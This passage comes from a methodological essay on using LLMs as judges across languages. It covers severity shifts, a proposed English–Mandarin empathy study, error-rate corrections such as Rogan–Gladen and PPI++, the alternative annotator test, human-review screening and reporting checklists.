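The judges' severity did not reliably stay the same between the two sets of essays. It changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and five of the eleven judges changed enough for Sunkavalli to flag them. This is weak evidence about the effect of language, because the essays also differed in genre, rubric and human raters. Replacing the five-part rubric with a single overall score changed severity almost as much (−0.79 to +0.41) on the same Portuguese essays.

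Some judges also compressed the scale. In two of the four English sets, every judge was relatively more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, but one set showed the opposite. In measurement-model terms, the judges' loadings relative to people's depended on the kind of essay, so a single offset would not make their scores comparable.

The Rasch model fitted poorly because each judge's scores for different criteria were too similar. Sunkavalli used the model only to describe the scores and checked its estimates of the judges' severity against simple averages, a precaution worth copying.

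### A study of English and Mandarin

The following design would test whether a judge's empathy scores for workplace messages are comparable between English and Mandarin. The numbers are suggestions.

Researchers would first choose 40 situations that occur in both settings, such as a bereavement or a refused request for leave. For each situation, people and models would write five replies in each language, from poor to excellent, without translating, giving 200 replies per language. Writers would also produce one matched pair of replies per situation, one in each language, and adapt them until a separate group of bilingual people judges them equally empathic. Some replies should be so good or so bad that both panels are likely to agree on them, as Lee and colleagues' panels did on 266 of their 626 images.

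The rubric would have five shared criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 with a description of behaviour at every level. Writing it in both languages at once makes it easier to avoid idioms that don't translate. The researchers should hold about ten cognitive interviews in each language before scoring begins. Criteria that matter in only one language can go into a separate score, which would not be compared between languages.

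| Raters | Number | What each scores |
|---|---|---|
| English panel | 24 | 80 English replies |
| Mandarin panel | 24 | 80 Mandarin replies |
| Bilingual raters | 16 | 30 English and 30 Mandarin replies |
| LLM judge | 1 | All 480 replies, three times |

Every reply would get eight ratings from the panel for its language. Bilingual raters would score all the matched pairs and 40 other replies in each language, giving each reply six ratings. No bilingual rater would score both versions of a pair, and half of them would start in each language. All the human raters would also score six vignettes that describe replies. Each panel should come from one region, such as Britain or mainland China, and the panels should be similar in age, education and jobs.

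The judge should score one criterion at a time. When Sunkavalli tried this, it roughly halved how much the scores for different criteria correlated beyond what the essays' quality explained. Otherwise, a judge that gave every criterion nearly the same score could make the structure look equivalent in both languages. The main run would use the English instructions and rubric, and a second run would use the Mandarin versions.

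The number of raters limits the study more than the number of replies. If individual raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference in strictness between two panels of 24 has a margin of error of about 0.28 points, however many replies they read. That is enough to detect the 0.6-point difference in the invented example, but barely enough to detect one of 0.3.

The researchers would first measure how well the raters in each panel agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with each panel. They would then test whether the structure, loadings and intercepts are the same in both cultures, first in the panels' scores and then in the judge's. They would use half the situations to find problems and the other half to confirm them. A Rasch model, linked through the bilingual raters, would estimate each reply's quality from the human ratings alone. Ordinal regression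 could then use those estimates to check each of the judge's criteria.

Finally, the researchers would add the judge to the Rasch model as two raters, one for each language, and compare how severe they are. The vignettes would provide a separate estimate of how much more generous one panel is than the other. If that estimate differs from the one based on the bilingual raters by more than the margin of error, at least one of these two links between the panels has failed.

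The researchers should decide before collecting any data which claims each result would allow.

| Result for the judge | Claims it would allow |
|---|---|
| Agrees well with the panel in only one language | Rankings in that language |
| Agrees well in both, but loadings differ | Rankings in each language |
| Loadings match, but intercepts or severities differ, or the two links conflict | Rankings, and comparisons of how much replies improved |
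| Loadings, intercepts and severities match, and the two links agree | All of these, and comparisons of average empathy between the languages |

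## Correcting the scores and deciding where a judge may be used

Most multilingual studies check their judge against people, but often not in every language where they use it. Of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, 23 compared the judge with people or with established labels in at least one language. Eight had no direct check, and two checked only whether the judge agreed with itself. One of the eight, on Nepali, justified using GPT-4o by citing earlier work on how many languages such models handle.

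The 23 include papers that checked only English. In one, GPT-4.1 judged how other models handled ambiguous references in five languages, including Chinese, but its 98% agreement with people was measured only on the English items. An overall figure can also hide a weakness in the quality that matters. In a study of legal summaries in German, French and Italian, the judge's scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as the articles of law cited, but at only 0.07 on clarity and coherence.

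The survey recommends testing the judge in every language where it will be used, keeping people involved, checking whether an older measure would do as well, and considering culture and subject area as well as language. Its checklist covers whether the model evaluates another model's output or labels existing text, alternative measures and additional judges, the languages tested and the statistical confidence for each, and how researchers chose the human raters. These are sensible items, but the checklist has no standard for how good a judge must be and no guidance on what to do with one that makes many mistakes.

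### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge labels a company's replies as tactful or not, and passes 70% of them in both English and Mandarin. The company then has people label some replies in each language and finds that the judge makes different errors in the two languages. The equal pass rates therefore don't show that the company serves both groups of customers equally well.

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. "Good" here means that the human panel would pass the reply. Sensitivity is 0.9 in both languages, but specificity is 0.8 in English and only 0.5 in Mandarin. For every 1,000 replies, this gives:

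| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 714 | 500 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 643 | 450 |
| Bad replies | 286 | 500 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 57 | 250 |
| All replies that the judge passes | 700 | 700 |

The judge's pass rate combines the good replies it passes with the bad ones it misses:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

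Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In English this is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. In Mandarin it is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%, which is 21 percentage points lower even though the raw scores are the same.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges. In the paper's test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, the formula reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six models.

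The formula corrects only the average, so the company knows that about 250 of the 700 Mandarin replies the judge passed are bad, but not which ones. The correction also assumes the panel's verdicts are right, so if the panel is prejudiced or unusually strict, the corrected figure will be skewed in the same way.

### The uncertainty from a small sample

The company only has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, based on the replies that people labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

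[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n replies, θ is the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₁ replies as good and m₀ as bad.

With 50 good and 50 bad Mandarin replies and a very large n, the margin of error is about 20 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Having the judge score another million replies would barely narrow this range because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, more automated judgements shrink only the first term. The other two terms depend on the human labels.

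The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, so a weak judge makes the corrected score much less precise. J is 0.7 in English and 0.4 in Mandarin. Because the variance is divided by J², a J of 0.4 increases it about sixfold. At zero, the judge passes good and bad replies equally often and no correction is possible.

The company could instead ignore the judge and use people's labels directly. If people label 100 randomly chosen Mandarin replies and pass 50, the estimate is 50% with a margin of about 10 points, half the margin after correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than direct labelling. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85 even in the most favourable case, when half the replies are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition,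 though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than most. GPT-4.1 Mini met it on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. People label a random sample of the replies, and the difference between their pass rate and the judge's on that sample corrects the judge's pass rate on the full set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

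Suppose people pass 50 of 100 Mandarin replies and the judge passes 70 of the same 100. The correction is −20 points, so the judge's 70% becomes 50%. In English, people pass 71 and the judge passes 70, so 70% becomes 71%. The method also works for average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from people's rate on the sample and adjusts it by only part of what the judge's scores suggest:

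corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the basic method, and if λ is 0, the judge's scores have no effect. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a weak judge has less influence. In this example, the best λ is about 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Mandarin.

The table below shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when people label 100 random replies in each language and the judge scores a very large number of replies.

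| Method | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 9.3 | 20.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| PPI++ | 6.4 | 8.8 |

The English judge is useful because, with PPI++, its scores narrow the margin as much as labelling about 90 more replies would. The Mandarin judge saves only about 25 labels, so if the company has to recruit a panel anyway, it might reasonably drop that judge and have the panel label more replies.

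The first correction does worse because it uses the sample only to estimate error rates and ignores the share of replies that people passed. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions under which prediction-powered methods are strictly more precise.

### When the labelled sample differs from the texts in use

Ignoring that share can help, though, when the labelled sample contains extra bad replies, which researchers often collect to study a judge's errors. Suppose 80 of the 100 labelled Mandarin replies are bad. The judge passes 18 of the 20 good ones and 40 of the 80 bad ones, 58 in all, while people pass 20. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the difference of 38 points from 70% and gets 32%. The judge still passes 90% of good replies and 50% of bad ones, so the first method correctly gives 50%.

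Neither method works if the judge's error rates differ between the sample and the texts in use. If the labelled bad replies are openly rude, the judge might fail 80% of them but only half of the subtler ones that customers receive. The first method would then report 71% instead of 50%. Applying English error rates to Mandarin replies leads to the same mistake.

Even within one language, correcting one chatbot's scores with the judge's error rates on another is risky. Suppose 60% of chatbot A's replies are good and 65% of chatbot B's are. The judge passes 90% of the good replies from each, but B's bad replies are blunter, so it catches 70% of them and only 50% of A's. It therefore passes 74% of A's replies and 69% of B's, which puts A ahead by 5 points even though B is better. Correcting both scores with the error rates for A gives 60% for A and 47.5% for B, which widens A's false lead to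 12.5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a real reversal of this kind in a test on exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers by Google's Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. This requires labelling replies from every system compared, which removes much of the hoped-for saving.

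### The alternative annotator test

A corrected average doesn't show whether a judge could replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a procedure for deciding this. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

The researcher leaves out one human rater and checks, for each text, whether that person or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining raters. The closer one scores a success, and both do if they tie. The judge "wins" against that person if its share of successes is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The researcher repeats this for each of the other raters and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The judge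 passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance of 0.20 lets a judge win even when it does worse than the expert. If the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% of texts, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the judge can still win with enough texts, because 0.70 is more than 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given what it saves, but not necessarily as good as the expert.

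When experts disagree, the result is often too uncertain for the judge to pass, which can be a useful warning that the rubric is vague. But if the experts hold two opposing views, a judge can pass without matching either. Suppose two experts give every message in a batch of condolences 1 out of 5 because they find the set phrases cold, and two give every message 5 because they find the same phrases proper. A judge that always answers 3 is two points from every expert. Each expert agrees with one colleague but is four points from the other two, so is further from the others on average than the judge is. The test therefore rates the judge above all four experts, even though none of them would give any of the messages a 3.

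Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their measure for numerical scores, the ideal judge gives the average of the panel's scores. When experts disagree on principle, researchers should test the judge separately against each group or use a version of the test that gives more weight to minority views.

When faults are rare, a judge could also pass by approving almost everything. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, passed when judging the factual consistency of news summaries. People had given a 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases, and Mistral was the only model tested that gave about as many 5s. A judge of tact could pass in the same way if most of the replies were tactful.

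*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, works even when different people rated different texts. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. All 11 text judges passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none did on persuasiveness.

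Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even random answers can pass. They also found that a judge can pass against the whole panel but fail against one group of raters. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four judges passed overall, but three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed when compared only with Latinx raters. A judge for Mandarin and English should therefore have to pass in each language separately. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters, such as native speakers' prejudice against learners.

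### Screening replies for human review

A judge's mistakes do the least harm when it only chooses which replies a person should read first. A false alarm wastes a minute or two of a reviewer's time, but a missed reply may insult a customer. The company therefore needs to know how many bad replies the judge misses in each language, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

In the example, the judge flags 300 replies per 1,000 in each language. Reviewers who read only those would miss 57 bad replies in English and 250 in Mandarin. The English screen could be useful, but the Mandarin one misses half the bad replies. A stricter threshold might help, but it would also cause more false alarms. In Korean, a rule that checks verb endings can run before the judge.

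Even a judge that catches all 50 bad replies in a test could have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed. They would expect to find about 8 bad replies per 100 in English and 36 per 100 in Mandarin, so they would soon notice the Mandarin problem.

### Ranking systems and comparing languages

A judge that is too generous can still rank chatbots within one language if it is equally generous to all of them. To check this, people should label replies from every chatbot, especially those near the top of the ranking. Researchers should treat chatbots as tied when their margins of error overlap substantially. A ranking error usually means that a company chooses a slightly worse chatbot, which it can correct later.

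Comparing two languages requires corrected scores for both and evidence that the two panels use the same standard. In the example, the 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points with PPI++ and 22 with the first correction, so the gap is clear only with PPI++. Unless bilingual raters or shared examples link the panels, even a clear gap may only mean that the Mandarin panel was stricter, and the company could spend money fixing good Mandarin replies. If it relied on the raw scores, it could also leave bad ones unfixed.

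### Training on the scores

Training a new model on a judge's scores needs stronger evidence than the other automated uses, because correcting the average doesn't correct the individual scores the model learns from. Suppose a developer gives the Mandarin judge pairs with one good reply and one bad one, and its errors on the two replies are independent. It passes only the good reply in 45% of pairs and only the bad one in 5%. In the other half, it gives both replies the same verdict, so the model learns nothing from them.

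Random errors like these mainly slow the training down. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, and then does so in every conversation. Before training, developers should check the judge on pairs of similar replies from the model they intend to train, including polite-sounding replies that miss the point. People who had no part in producing the training scores should then compare the new model's replies with the old model's. This comparison is needed because the judge's scores in *MENLO* showed more than twice the improvement that people saw. A second judge is a poor substitute for these people if it shares the first one's errors. If the judge's scores keep rising while human ratings stay flat, developers should stop training.

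### Judging emotional support

An average is also a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to use on emotional support. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 against experts' ratings of the support chatbots gave queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed overall. When the researchers looked at the ten rated qualities separately, all six models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The failures were often on qualities that needed more emotional intelligence or an understanding of the person's circumstances.

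The same change to a prompt helped one judge and hurt another. In tests that each used 100 texts and three experts, adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average share of wins from 2% to 61% but lowered GPT-4o's from 55% to 3%. Newer models may do better, but a change of model or prompt calls for a new test.

A judge could help supervisors find replies with unsolicited advice, which Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised well in English. It shouldn't decide alone whether a distressed person received adequate support, because a single dismissive reply can do serious harm and Gemini recognised dismissive replies worst. Before using a judge for more than this, developers would need separate results for each quality in the language concerned, a test with many dismissive replies, and ratings from both clinicians and people who have been in the situation. Any sign that someone is in danger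 should go to a trained person, whatever score the judge gives.

### What to disclose

Calderon and colleagues and the multilingual survey both provide reporting lists. Combined with the requirements for correcting scores, they suggest that anyone who publishes a judge's results should state:

- the judge's exact name and version, the date of the run, its settings, and whether it comes from the same developer as any system it judged
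- the full prompt and rubric, their language, the language of the texts, and any translation
- whether the judge saw one reply or two, how the researchers handled order and ties, and how often repeated verdicts changed
- who the human raters were, including their region, language background, expertise, training, pay and conflicts of interest
- how many people rated each text, how well they agreed, and how the researchers settled disagreements
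- how the researchers chose the labelled texts, and how many were good and bad in each language
- sensitivity, specificity and their margins of error for each language and system, or the equivalent figures for graded scores
- the raw and corrected results, the correction method, and results for each quality and panel
- the results of any simpler measure, and the uses for which nobody tested the judge.

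The judge passed 70% of the Mandarin replies in the example, but the corrected pass rate was 50%, plus or minus 9 points, based on 100 randomly chosen replies that a mainland Chinese panel labelled. The judge's sensitivity was 0.90 (plus or minus 0.08) and its specificity was 0.50 (plus or minus 0.14).
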